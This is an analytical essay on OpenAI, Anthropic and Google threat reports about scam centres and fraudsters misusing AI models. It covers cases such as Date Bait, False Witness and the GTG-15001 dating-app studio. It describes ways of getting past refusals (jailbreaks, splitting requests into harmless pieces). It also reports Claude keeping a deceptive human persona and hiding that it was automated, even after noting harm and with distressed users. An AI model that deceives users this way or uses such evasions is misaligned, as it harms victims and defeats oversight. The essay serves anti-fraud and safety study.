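# What AI companies' threat reports show about scammers who use their models

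## What the reports are and how they are made

A threat report is an AI company's published account of misuse that it found on its own service and acted against. Three companies publish such reports regularly: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Much of their reporting concerns hackers, spies and propagandists, and coverage of fraud began later. OpenAI began reporting in February 2024 and published its first scam cases a year later. Many of its scam cases lead back to scam centres, which are organised workplaces for online fraud. These centres are often in Southeast Asia, and their bosses often hold the workers by force.

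A reader could take these reports as evidence that the companies' safeguards work, since the companies found the scammers and removed them. A reader could also conclude only that scammers use whatever tool is available, and that a blocked scammer carries on with another model or with none (displacement).

### The publishers and their reports

Each company has a team for this work. Anthropic's is its Threat Intelligence team and Google's is the Google Threat Intelligence Group. OpenAI's *AI Safety in the Real World* (2025), a page of recorded talks, lists an Intelligence and Investigations team and a principal investigator, Ben Nimmo. The main reports are these:

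- February 2024: OpenAI begins public threat reporting.
- 29 January 2025: Google publishes its first report, on state-backed groups that used Gemini, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google report finds state-based hackers are using AI for research* (2025).
- February 2025: OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) contains the company's first scam cases. One is a romance-baiting scam, also called pig butchering, which builds a false romance and then draws the victim into paying or investing. Another is a task scam, which promises pay for trivial online tasks and then demands deposits to release the earnings.
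- March 2025: Anthropic publishes a report on misuse of Claude.
- 5 June 2025: OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) announces a report of ten cases, among which OpenAI includes a likely task scam from Cambodia.
- August 2025: Anthropic reports on data extortion, ransomware and North Koreans who used Claude to obtain remote jobs by fraud.
- October 2025: OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) has a chapter on scam networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, which the company also put online separately as *Scam operations* (2025).
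- November 2025: Anthropic reports on a largely autonomous hacking campaign, and Google updates its January findings.
- 25 February 2026: OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) announces the full report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), with two scam operations that very likely ran from Cambodia.
- 31 July 2026: OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) deals with a single Cambodian network.
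- September 2026: Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026, with scams and fraud as one of seven areas of harm.

Some OpenAI reports are about covert propaganda and include no scams. One is *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026), published in June. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes another, from August, in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, and Bot Mutiny (2026) describes a third, from October, in *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*.

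Google's reports draw on a different mix of evidence. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the January 2025 report was based on research done during 2024. It looked at how government-backed groups used the Gemini web application, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Nation state backed groups using AI for malicious purposes* (2025). Since Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published on 5 November, the updates have also covered ordinary criminals and looked beyond Google's own service. The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of 11 May 2026 combined what the group saw on Gemini with its own research and with incident-response work by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. Other editions are dated 12 February, 8 September and 16 November 2026.

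### Closed models, open-weight models and the API

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use closed models. A closed model runs only on its provider's servers, so the provider can monitor how it is used and cut off access. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run them, and the developer can't see how the model is used after that.

OpenAI ran into that limit in a surveillance case from February 2025. It had banned ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, whose operators were debugging code for a tool to monitor social media. The model most often listed in the code as the tool's engine was a Llama model, an open-weight model from Meta. OpenAI could read the code because the operators had asked ChatGPT to fix it, but it could not see whether, how or where anyone ran it.

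People can use a closed model by typing into a chatbot or by having software send requests through the API, an interface for programs. The software identifies itself with a key, a string of characters that belongs to a particular customer. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a key written into the code of PROMPTFLUX, an experimental piece of malware. The malware used the Gemini API to request new code that would help it evade antivirus software, and one version told the model to rewrite the whole program every hour.

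Scammers in OpenAI's reports mostly used ChatGPT accounts rather than the API. The romance-baiting case of February 2025 and the network of July 2026 both consisted of ChatGPT accounts. In February 2026 OpenAI reported an operation it named "Date Bait", which used a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer so that an automated chatbot could greet the targets of a fake dating agency. OpenAI described this combination as unusual. "API misuse" is therefore a poor name for the whole subject, because it leaves out much of the scam record.

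An API key can also mislead investigators, because the customer it belongs to may be another victim. Anthropic described extortionists who stole a victim's AI API key and used it for about three weeks in attacks on other organisations.

"Safeguards" here means everything a provider does against misuse. Providers train models to refuse certain requests, use classifiers (screening programs) to flag or block suspicious traffic, and have people investigate, ban accounts and share leads. For Gemini, Google lists classifiers, protections inside the model and the disabling of malicious accounts.

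Refusing requests can only partly prevent fraud, because many of the things criminals ask for seem harmless. OpenAI gave translating a text, modifying code and creating a website as examples of grey-zone requests, which look the same whether they come from an honest user or a criminal. It wrote that it therefore looks at patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions". A model has no reason to refuse to translate a friendly message about golf from Chinese into English, but an investigator has more evidence of fraud after seeing the same account write affectionately to a series of strangers under an invented biography.

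### The course of an investigation

Investigations begin with a lead, which in the scam cases has often come from another company. Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp, supplied the lead for one cluster of Cambodian accounts that OpenAI banned before its February 2025 report, and WhatsApp supplied the one for the network of July 2026. A lead can also come from the provider's own screening. After a hacker used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations, Anthropic built a classifier to detect that kind of activity sooner. Occasionally, scammers contact an investigator directly, as when a Cambodian operation sent bulk text messages to American phone numbers and an OpenAI investigator received one.

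One account seldom reveals much, so investigators look for related ones. In the surveillance case, OpenAI grouped accounts that were active during mainland Chinese business hours and whose users wrote prompts in Chinese. The volume and variety of the requests suggested that people were typing them by hand, and one account seemed to have several users. Users' slips also help investigators. In February 2026, OpenAI pointed out that the users of another set of accounts drafted emails from a supposed Hong Kong consultancy but wrote their prompts in Simplified characters, which are used on the mainland, while Hong Kong typically uses Traditional ones. In a phishing case, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages. That is a much stronger link than office hours, which fit everyone in the same time zone. The reports often use "likely" and "very likely"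 because the strength of the evidence varies this much.

The investigators then read what the users typed and what the model wrote back. OpenAI uses AI for part of this work and calls it a "force multiplier" for its expert teams. The company could use the prompts in the romance-baiting case to reconstruct the scammers' whole routine, from a first public comment to the invented fee that stopped a victim from withdrawing money.

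A draft in a chat log does not prove that anyone sent it, so investigators look for the same text online. OpenAI found one of the romance scammers' comments on Facebook, under a discussion of golf, next to a profile picture copied from an American influencer. In the surveillance case, the company never found the operators' comments about Chinese dissidents. An Iranian propagandist reworded articles before publication, which made them harder to match. OpenAI used its own models to compare the meaning of the two versions, and the results suggested that one was a rewrite of the other. These methods work far better for public posts than for private chats, where much of a romance scam takes place.

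The companies then ban the accounts. Google disables the accounts and cloud projects involved and passes what it has learned to Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, which adjusts the classifiers and the model. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that scam centres very often try to start again after a ban, with some change in their behaviour. In the July 2026 case, OpenAI took steps to make it harder for the network to come back, but did not describe them.

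Providers also share their findings with other companies and with authorities. After OpenAI banned the romance-baiting accounts, it gave its findings to other companies, and Meta's own investigation pointed to a newly opened scam compound in Cambodia. In a North Korean hacking case, OpenAI submitted web addresses that hosted previously unknown malicious files to an online scanning service, and several security vendors now detect the files. The reports seldom describe what authorities did with the information they received.

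Publication is the last step, and companies publish only some of their cases. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them as the most notable and novel. OpenAI counted more than 40 networks that it had disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025, but that figure covers every kind of misuse, and readers cannot work out from it how many scammers the company missed. The reports are much better evidence of how scam operations work from the inside than of how common they are.

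### What a provider can and cannot see

In its February 2025 report, OpenAI argued that AI companies have a "unique vantage point" on crime. It reasoned that criminals bring a model several tasks at once, from debugging code to writing posts, so the AI company can connect activities that look unrelated when seen by email and internet providers, or by the websites and social networks where the material ends up. In one small example, an account wrote for two Iranian propaganda operations that outside researchers had treated as separate. But OpenAI called AI companies a "complementary line of defense", provided that they have the means to detect and investigate, and added that nobody has a monopoly on detection.

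In fraud cases, AI companies get their best view of the scammers' internal office work. OpenAI reported that a scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to draw up schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage its accounts. Users in the July 2026 network kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines. Users in the Date Bait operation produced daily reports estimating how much they could still take from each target, and some individual users told the model outright that they were scammers, one of them in a request for tax advice. A social network would see the advertisement or the fake profile but none of this internal activity. Propagandists also use the models for internal work. According to Bot Mutiny, the main use of ChatGPT in the Russian operation of October 2026 was to write internal reports to a superior.

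AI providers mostly cannot see payments. Conversations in the first romance-baiting case mentioned transactions of thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not see whether anyone had paid. A year later, OpenAI wrote that its primary evidence on Date Bait was "the scammers' own inputs". These suggested that the scammers had hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure. Such figures may be inflated, because workers who report to a boss in a scam centre have a strong reason to exaggerate.

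Victims are nearly as hard to see, because they appear in the model's conversations only when a scammer pastes in their messages for translation or a reply. Sometimes there is outside confirmation, as when the FBI and at least one real law firm issued public warnings about the second scam in the February 2026 report, in which the scammers posed as lawyers who could recover stolen money.

A provider also cannot see what the same people do with other companies' models. OpenAI acknowledged in February 2026 that they may use different models at different points in their work. Published reports can fill in some of this missing information. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an influence operation that used Claude. OpenAI traced it to an actor it had disrupted the year before and credited the detail in Anthropic's report for the connection.

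## What scammers used the models for

Most of the scammers in these reports used models to write or translate messages. In June 2025 OpenAI described the routine behind the messages as three stages, the "ping", the "zing" and the "sting". The ping is the first contact with a stranger, for example a text message or an online advertisement. The zing makes the target easier to manipulate by appealing to an emotion, such as excitement about easy money, romantic attraction or fear of a fine. The sting is the demand for money. Scammers sometimes combine the ping and the zing in one message.

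### Operation "Wrong Number"

OpenAI drew the pattern from a task scam it named "Wrong Number", which probably ran from Cambodia. The scammers wrote job offers in English, Spanish, German, Swahili, Haitian Creole and Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda.

For the ping, the scammers texted what looked like a random set of British mobile numbers, offering high pay for trivial work such as liking social media posts. One version offered more than $5 for a single TikTok like. OpenAI's investigators found sellers on online marketplaces who charged less than $10 for a thousand likes, so the supposed employer was offering more than 500 times the going rate.

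People who replied moved to WhatsApp and then to a "mentor" on Telegram. The first messages they received there do not appear to have come from ChatGPT. They were routine and would have suited any target, so the scammers had little need for a model. Most of the network's requests were for translation. A Chinese-speaking operator would paste in a target's message to have it translated into Chinese, then write a reply in Chinese and have it translated into the target's language.

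Operators used these translated chats for the zing, mixing instructions about the tasks with encouragement about earnings and bonuses. They showed some targets their supposed earnings so far, or sent them a small payment to build trust. They urged others to recruit friends, sometimes by hosting a dinner. At least one user asked ChatGPT to write a conversation in which several invented people discussed their earnings.

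In the sting, some targets had to pay a deposit, which could reach several hundred dollars soon after they joined. Others had to pay a "handling fee", or buy cryptocurrency and send it to a "merchant" with a promise of reimbursement. In one Telegram message, the scammers asked for only £20 worth of cryptocurrency.

OpenAI could not tell how many people paid, but some "employees" demanded refunds in the chats, and complaints elsewhere online also suggested that people had lost money. Other people, apparently genuine, defended the fake companies on social media. This may be because some of the companies, according to public reporting, used new recruits' joining fees to pay existing workers just enough to keep them interested.

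### Old playbooks

Anthropic's first fraud case also involved help with language. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a fraudster who posed as a hiring manager at real companies, pasted in clumsy English and asked Claude to rewrite it as a native speaker would. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) includes three more technical cases, in which criminals dealt in stolen data, stolen payment cards and synthetic identities (false identities for use in fraud). The table lists these cases and OpenAI's, except for the four that this section describes at length.

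| Report | Origin | Type of fraud | Task given to the model | Stated impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2025 | Apparently Cambodia | Romance-baiting scam | Translate chats between Chinese and Japanese or English; write replies in the voice of a flirtatious young woman | Chats mentioned transactions of thousands of dollars; many attempts failed |
| OpenAI, February 2025 | Apparently Cambodia | Task scam with fake reviews | Translate chats between Urdu and English; proofread imitation brand websites | Probably few targets paid, but some did |
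| Anthropic, March 2025 | Not stated | Recruitment fraud, mainly in Eastern Europe | Polish English; write interview questions | No confirmed victims |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | User of a Russian-language forum | Profiling of malware victims | Sort stolen browsing data and build profiles | No figures |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Spanish-speaking operator | Shop for stolen payment cards | Write software that checks whether cards work | No figures |
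| Anthropic, August 2025 | Not stated | Synthetic identity service | Build parts of the service | No figures |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Probably Cambodia | Fake investment firms | Write as invented experts; translate staged group chats | No figures |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Very probably Myanmar | Scam centre, schemes not specified | Write scam material; do office work | No figures |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Very probably Nigeria | Investment scam | Advise on advertising to wealthy Latin Americans and on hiding the scammers' location | No figures |
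| OpenAI, February 2026 ("False Witness") | Very probably Cambodia | Fake recovery of stolen money | Translate chats; forge lawyers' credentials | Perhaps thousands of dollars per victim, unverified |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Probably Poipet, Cambodia | Investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams | Write and translate chats; forge documents | Perhaps hundreds of targets; individual losses of thousands of dollars, unverified |

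In October 2025, OpenAI concluded that most of the scam activity it had disrupted "centered on fitting AI into existing scam playbooks". Every scam operation it had banned that year used AI mainly to work faster or on a larger scale.

The individual cases support that conclusion. In the task scam of February 2025, a "recruiter" advertised remote work at rates such as $300 a day for a few hours. A "mentor" then gave the target a training account and 25 to 35 fake reviews to submit each day, and the account showed fast-growing earnings. To withdraw the earnings, the target had to pay an "activation fee", with money from friends or family if necessary. "Wrong Number" followed a very similar routine, although its scammers worked in different languages and offered a different task. Scammers could carry out every step without AI if they had staff who spoke the target's language.

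One of the Cambodian networks from October 2025 also invited people to a WhatsApp group where about half a dozen accounts were discussing investments. One account posed as an expert and the others as investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers controlled all of them and had ChatGPT translate the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block. Cambodian scammers told the model to leave out em dashes, which many internet users had come to treat as a sign of AI writing.

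Some operations also used the models to forge documents. The scammers in "False Witness" targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. They invented at least six law firms that offered to recover the money, falsely claimed to work under the supervision of the International Criminal Court, and promised to charge nothing until the victim had everything back. Then they asked for a 15% "service fee", a deposit or a consultation fee. They used OpenAI's models to make a New York bar association membership card, attorney registration records, and confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from seeking outside help. Their most common request, though, was for translation, sometimes with an instruction to reply in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer.

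The network around Poipet, a city in Cambodia, ran several kinds of fraud at once. Some users built trust through dating personas and then recommended cryptocurrency or gold trading. Others offered fake gambling bonuses, or posed as police officers and demanded fines for serious crimes. The network used ChatGPT to make images of passports, legal notices, stock-purchase confirmations and a cryptocurrency trading screen. It also made social media advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, accommodation and visas. OpenAI found references to apparent detention and escape attempts in the network's conversations, so some of the users may have been victims too.

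A ban stops operations like these from using the model for translation, copywriting and sometimes forgery, but they keep their workers, phone numbers and payment accounts. OpenAI judged that how a scam is distributed, such as through bulk text messages or targeted advertisements, plays a significant part in its success, regardless of how much the scammers use AI.

Anthropic went further, concluding from its August 2025 cases that criminals now use AI at every stage of fraud, from choosing victims to making money from them. The card shop is its best example. The operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software that rotated between three card-checking services, switched automatically when one failed, and spaced out its requests to avoid detection. Anthropic wrote that such work would typically require teams of skilled developers. That is plausible, but Anthropic gave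 no figures for the cards checked or the money stolen. Its account of the synthetic identity service is weaker still, because it repeats the card shop's details word for word.

The loss figures in the table come mostly from the scammers' own unverified messages. Those messages also show failures, which are easier to believe because scammers have little reason to invent them. Some targets of the romance-baiting scam told the scammers to leave them alone or called the approach a scam. In the task scam of February 2025, "mentors" kept asking why people had stopped replying, and OpenAI inferred that few targets paid.

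### From typed requests to automated conversations

In the cases above, a person usually copied messages back and forth between the model and the target. In three other cases, scammers automated more of the conversation.

#### The Telegram bot

In August 2025 Anthropic reported on a Telegram bot with over 10,000 monthly users, which its operators marketed for romance scams. Users could access several AI models through simple commands. The operators advertised Claude as the "high EQ model", meaning high emotional intelligence, and used other companies' models for images. The bot's own messages were mainly in Chinese, while the intended victims were in countries including the United States, Japan and South Korea.

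Anthropic had followed a lead from an independent researcher. Frank on Fraud's *Super-AI Scammers ChatGPT* (2025), a set of slides from June, shows what appears to be the same service. Its Telegram channel had more than 81,000 members, all of whom could read the requests. Users asked for compliments to send to a target, pictures of scenery in Sydney, and a photograph to show that the persona had been in hospital. They could put one person's face on another's body by typing two letters and uploading two images. One user asked for an English translation of a Chinese message to a man called Peter. In it, the sender told him to rest more because of his blood pressure, praised his daughter and looked forward to going to the supermarket with him.

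Neither number is a count of victims. Channel members may include people who only watched, and a monthly user may have sent one request or hundreds. Scammers still had to choose what to ask the bot for and pass the result on to the target. The bot's main advantage was that users could get text, translations and pictures in one place without an account at any AI company.

#### Operation "Date Bait"

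In the "Date Bait" operation, described in OpenAI's February 2026 report, targets chatted directly with a model. The scammers, who very probably worked in Cambodia, went after young Indonesian men through a fake dating and escort agency called "Klub Romantis". They wrote the agency's advertisements with ChatGPT and paid social networks to show them to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements linked to an AI chatbot instructed to play a flirtatious receptionist. It offered a menu of types of women and relationships, then sent the man to Telegram with a promotional code and a link that let the scammers track him.

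On Telegram, the scammers continued the conversation in increasingly romantic and sexual language, using both human workers with ChatGPT and automated replies through the API. The receptionist persona invited the man to join a dating platform called "LoveCode" or "SexAction". There he saw profiles of supposedly available women and a stream of AI-generated announcements congratulating invented clients on their prizes. A "mentor" then took over and pressed him to complete a series of "missions", each requiring a larger payment than the last. These could include buying a VIP card, supporting a chosen woman in a competition or putting down a hotel deposit.

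The scammers called the final and largest payment the "kill". They invented charges to obtain it, such as a "verification deposit", and in one letter they demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a nonexistent data-processing error. Once a victim had paid as much as he could, they blocked him on Telegram and marked the case as closed.

The operation was organised like a sales company, with departments for lead generation, reception and supervision. The scammers used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers and to help connect their software to OpenAI's API. OpenAI described the network as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but the hundreds of people in the scammers' messages were targets, and many may never have paid.

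In this scam, the software greeted the men and split the early conversation with human staff, then a human mentor took over for the payments. OpenAI thought the targeted advertisements were a key reason people responded, more so than the AI-written text.

#### GTG-15001

The most automated case is GTG-15001, which Anthropic published in September 2026. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's term for people who abuse AI. An app studio based in China used Claude to build a network of more than 20 dating apps and to pose as most of the people on them. The studio told its users, who were in the United States, that the service was fully human.

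Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, which talked with at least 25,000 people and accounted for about 2.36 million messages, or at most about 94 for each of those people. Each persona averaged no more than about 36 messages a day, which one person could type by hand, but automation let the studio run thousands of personas at the same time. These figures are more reliable than those in most scam cases because they measure traffic and do not rely on a scammer's claims, but they do not show how much money anyone lost.

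The studio divided the work among several models and real people:

- Claude held the conversations. Its instructions were to follow a fixed sequence of stages, never admit to being automated, and deflect requests for photographs or video calls.
- A smaller model from another company suggested short replies for the human workers, rated the attractiveness of faces, and screened photographs and voice recordings.
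- An image-editing model made the personas' pictures.
- Gig workers, whom the studio recruited by invitation, took live video calls and followed users back on social media.

Users saw about three AI personas for every real person and had no way to tell them apart. The workers were there mainly to make the apps look authentic. In each conversation, the smaller model offered a worker three possible replies, and tapping one stopped Claude from sending its own. The studio paid workers per message, call or follow, and let them cash out after earning a small amount.

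Other software generated fake likes and profile visitors, played recorded video when no worker was free, and kept track of users who seemed to doubt that their matches were human. The studio also deceived Apple and Google, whose staff review apps before sale. One part of the apps' interface appeared only during a review, and the studio could hide the feature that sent payments to outside processors. It also gave components different names in each app to make it harder for the stores to link the apps.

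The sting was also unusual. Users had a limited number of matches and messages and bought more with in-app coins, so the studio made its money from the conversation itself and didn't need a fake investment or a final "kill". Anthropic did not estimate how much users spent.

In GTG-15001, Claude handled most of the conversation and people did the few things it could not, whereas in "Date Bait" human workers handled the most profitable part of the fraud. A ban would therefore hurt the GTG-15001 studio more than it would hurt a scam centre that mainly needs translations, at least until the studio could connect its personas to another model. Yet Anthropic wrote that the studio used no new technique for misusing models, and called the case a much larger "cousin" of the Telegram bot.

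The three cases show what scammers can automate, but they are poor evidence that most scammers have done so, because the companies presented the cases as notable or unusual.

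## Whether the reports show that safeguards work

When OpenAI published its October 2025 report, Michael Flossman, who leads its threat intelligence engineering team, told reporters that the company's safeguards had "worked as intended", according to Scripps News. He meant that the models had refused clearly malicious requests. Scammers can get a lot of help without making such requests, so a provider also has to find scammers and stop them from using its models.

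### Refusal

Google's January 2025 report on Gemini, *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, covers refusals at length but contains very little about scams. Google started from government-backed hackers and propagandists it was already tracking, matched them to activity on the Gemini web application, and had human analysts and language models review their prompts. It found hacking groups from more than 20 countries using Gemini, with the heaviest use from Iran and China.

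Google concluded that Gemini's safety measures "restricted content that would enhance adversary capabilities". Gemini still helped these users with everyday work such as summarising, explaining and simple coding. A few of them tried jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training. They copied the prompts from public sources and added a request, such as one for ransomware, and Gemini declined. One state-backed group asked for code to flood a website with traffic and abandoned the session when Gemini refused.

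These users made little effort to get past the safeguards, but by November 2025 Google was reporting that some attackers posed as students or researchers to obtain restricted information. Google's test of success is also better suited to hackers, who may need a capability they lack, than to scammers, who often need only a fluent reply in a language they can't write.

Google's January report covers ordinary criminals in one short box, which describes advertisements on underground forums for unrestricted chatbots, and criminals who used manipulated video and voice recordings in business email scams. None of this came from conversations with Gemini. The closest activity to fraud in the Gemini data involved a group of North Koreans who drafted cover letters and asked about salaries, probably to get remote jobs under false identities. Google remarked that many of these topics would be common for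 any job seeker.

OpenAI's evidence on refusal also comes mainly from hacking. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests" in the hacking cases it had disrupted. One Russian-speaking malware developer got around this by asking for separate pieces of code, each harmless by itself, and probably put them together elsewhere. Anthropic's Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian who was building surveillance malware, but it also did less well when he split the work into small tasks over several sessions.

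Scammers seldom need to go to that trouble. In Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data*, the company's lead investigator of scams, Jack Stubbs, calls "basic translation work" the most common misuse by scammers. A model that refused to translate flirtation or talk about investments would turn away far more honest users than criminals. Anthropic describes the same difficulty in biology. It concluded that a classifier that can't tell what a user intends can't both permit useful research and prevent harm, so it wants to offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to verified users. That may be practical for laboratories, but it is hard to imagine verifying everyone who wants a letter translated.

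Some of the scammers' requests were much less ambiguous. ChatGPT made a fake bar association card for "False Witness" and wrote reports for "Date Bait" on how much to take from each target. OpenAI mentions no refusal in either case or in the scam cases it published in October 2025 and July 2026. The models may have refused some requests that OpenAI didn't report, but these cases contain no evidence that a refusal stopped a scammer.

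GTG-15001, the Chinese dating-app studio, is the clearest failure of safeguards. Anthropic sampled the conversations and found that Claude stayed in persona in effectively all of them. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Anthropic wrote that neither the deception nor the way the studio made money was visible in any single exchange. This only partly explains the failure, because the same instructions told Claude never to admit to being automated. An honest companion app might include a similar line, but its customers would know that they were talking to software.

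In a small number of the sampled exchanges, Claude mentioned the harm in its reasoning, the working text that a model writes before its answer. It still carried on in persona, even with some users who had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Anthropic did not publish the size of the sample, so readers can't tell how often this happened across the 2.36 million messages.

### Detection

If refusal rarely stops scammers, more depends on finding them. OpenAI and Anthropic have explained how some of their scam cases came to light:

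| Case | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| Cambodian cluster, February 2025 | Lead from Meta |
| "Wrong Number", June 2025 | A scam text reached an OpenAI investigator |
| Telegram bot for romance scammers, August 2025 | Lead from an independent researcher |
| Cambodian fake investment groups, October 2025 | A scam text reached an OpenAI investigator |
| Myanmar scam centre and Nigerian investment scam, October 2025 | Not stated |
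| "Date Bait" and "False Witness", February 2026 | Not stated |
| Network around Poipet, July 2026 | Lead from WhatsApp |
| GTG-15001, September 2026 | Not stated |

Three of these cases began with a tip from outside. In two others the scammers happened to text someone who investigates scams, although in the October case OpenAI does not say whether the text started the investigation or only contributed to it. Such texts are useful leads, but companies cannot plan on receiving them. *Event Recap* (Dreazen, 2025) describes one that Stubbs received from a Cambodian number, promising easy money for "simple tasks". Stubbs pasted it into ChatGPT, which pointed out the warning signs.

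None of the known leads came from a provider's own screening, but this doesn't prove that the screening fails. Companies have good reason to keep quiet about how their filters work, and automatic systems may ban many scammers who never appear in a case study. Anthropic says that most of the GTG-15001 accounts belonged to Chinese proxy networks, which pass on requests for customers who want to hide their location. Anthropic's general measures against account abuse often catch such accounts, so they may remove some scammers without identifying them as scammers.

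It is also unclear how quickly the companies find scams. Anthropic counted GTG-15001's messages over two weeks in April 2026, but did not say how long the studio had been using Claude by then.

Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (August 2025) reports that WhatsApp, Meta and OpenAI disrupted a scam centre in Cambodia. The centre offered money for fake likes, recruited people into a pyramid scheme for renting scooters, and promoted cryptocurrency investments. The fake-likes scheme appears to be "Wrong Number".

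Meta argued that scam centres move people between services so that each company has "only a limited view" of the scam. This is a good reason for companies to share leads, and it means that OpenAI could monitor its own service perfectly and still miss most of what the scammers were doing. In the first half of 2025, WhatsApp banned more than 6.8 million accounts linked to scam centres, and Meta says it caught accounts before the centres could use them. This is Meta's own count, and it can't be compared directly with OpenAI's count of networks because one network may hold many accounts. But it suggests that the few published ChatGPT cases cover a small part of the scam industry.

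### Bans and shared leads

Scam centres often try to start again after a ban closes their accounts. OpenAI reports that when WhatsApp banned a Cambodian operation's fake investment groups, the scammers told their targets and the OpenAI investigator that a competitor had falsely reported the groups.

Resellers make it easier for banned users to return. The GTG-15001 studio obtained Claude through resellers based in China and rotated between accounts, so losing any single account would have disrupted it little. Anthropic banned what it called a "fleet of throwaway organizations", along with accounts that the studio's employees held directly. It did not say whether the studio regained access.

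Banned users can return quickly, as another case in the same report shows, although it did not involve fraud. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave biology researchers covert access to AI models. The operator regained access within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities.

The companies reply that bans still hinder criminals, and that one investigation can expose a whole network. Stubbs said at an OpenAI event that his team was "making life harder" for people who misuse its models, according to Dreazen. After banning the network around Poipet, OpenAI passed its findings to other companies and the authorities, and argued that effective action must target the criminal organisations as well as their scams. OpenAI has also signed an industry accord against online fraud, and Stubbs told Fox News he hoped it would lead to more information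 sharing.

The GTG-15001 case best shows why sharing information could matter more than a ban. Anthropic told the other AI companies how the studio was using their models. It also gave Apple and Google the identities the studio published its apps under and details of how it evaded their reviews. The studio could replace Claude with another model, but it would struggle to reach American users without the two main app stores. Anthropic does not say what Apple and Google did with the information.

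The argument about costs is plausible, but the reports include no figures on these cases to support it. To judge it, readers would need to know how long banned scam networks usually stay away, how much they pay for new access, and how many never return.

There is some evidence from outside the AI companies that publicly exposing an operation changes its behaviour, though it concerns propaganda rather than scams. "Stop News", a Russian operation, had used unusually many AI-generated pictures. VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference, found that the operation's use of them had "fallen drastically" since Meta and OpenAI published reports on it. OpenAI, which quotes the finding, saw the same change when the operation came back to ChatGPT. But the operation was still using ChatGPT, mainly for text, and was also making videos with other companies' tools.

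### The three-to-one estimate

In October 2025 OpenAI also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers use it for scams. It said people use it to identify scams "millions of times a month".

The estimate implies a lot of misuse, even though it sounds reassuring. "Up to" means that people check for scams at most three times as often as scammers use the model. "Millions" of checks a month means at least two million, so scammers would be using ChatGPT at least a third of that, or about 670,000 times a month.

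The true number could be much higher. OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping*, a newsletter from late September 2025, reported around 15 million "scam check" messages a month. If the ratio is also based on messages, scammers were sending at least 5 million a month.

OpenAI has not published what it counted. Its newsletter compares people with attempts, reporting three people protecting themselves for each "scammer attempt", while Dreazen's summary of Stubbs's talk compares interactions with attempts. An attempt might be one message or a month of conversation, and the choice greatly changes the count. GTG-15001 drew 2.36 million messages from Claude in two weeks. If each message counted as an attempt, a single automated operation at that rate would make nearly 5 million attempts a month.

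OpenAI has not published its method either. To count scam uses, it has to recognise them, which is hard when a request could also have a legitimate purpose. If the estimate includes only the misuse OpenAI spotted, the real amount is larger and the ratio lower. Automatic labelling could also overcount, for example by including a novelist's requests about a fictional swindler. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer figure.

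Even an exact ratio of scam checks to uses by scammers would not show whether the benefit outweighs the harm, because a scammer can send one text to thousands of phones, while a scam check helps one person, who was suspicious enough to ask. According to a poll in OpenAI's newsletter, 78% of older Americans were concerned about falling for a scam, but only 16% had used AI to help spot one, compared with 36% of all adults. OpenAI says that ChatGPT correctly identified every scam operation in the October report for at least some users, but the company gives no figure for how often the model gets such questions wrong.

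Stubbs argued that giving everyone an easy way to check a suspicious message "will do far more to prevent harm" than banning any number of scammers his team can detect, Dreazen reports. He may be right, though he was speaking at an event meant to promote that use of ChatGPT. Still, his modest view of bans carries some weight because his job includes finding scammers to ban.

### The limits of case reports as evidence

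Every scam case in these reports ends with a ban, because a company can only write about scammers it has found. The reports would look much the same whether the company caught nine in ten scammers or one in a thousand. The three-to-one estimate doesn't show what share were caught, because nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many scammers were behind those uses or how many of the uses led to a ban.

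The reports also lack a comparison group. To learn whether safeguards reduce fraud, a researcher would have to check whether scammers who lost access to the models took less money than similar scammers who kept it. The companies seldom know how much a scam's victims lost, and in February 2026 OpenAI wrote that its evidence was too fragmentary to reliably compare the scams it had disrupted.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also choose which cases to publish, and all three gain if customers and governments see them as vigilant. A preference for striking cases, which Anthropic acknowledges, probably makes scammers look more advanced than most are. The reports can't include undetected scammers, which makes the safeguards look better.

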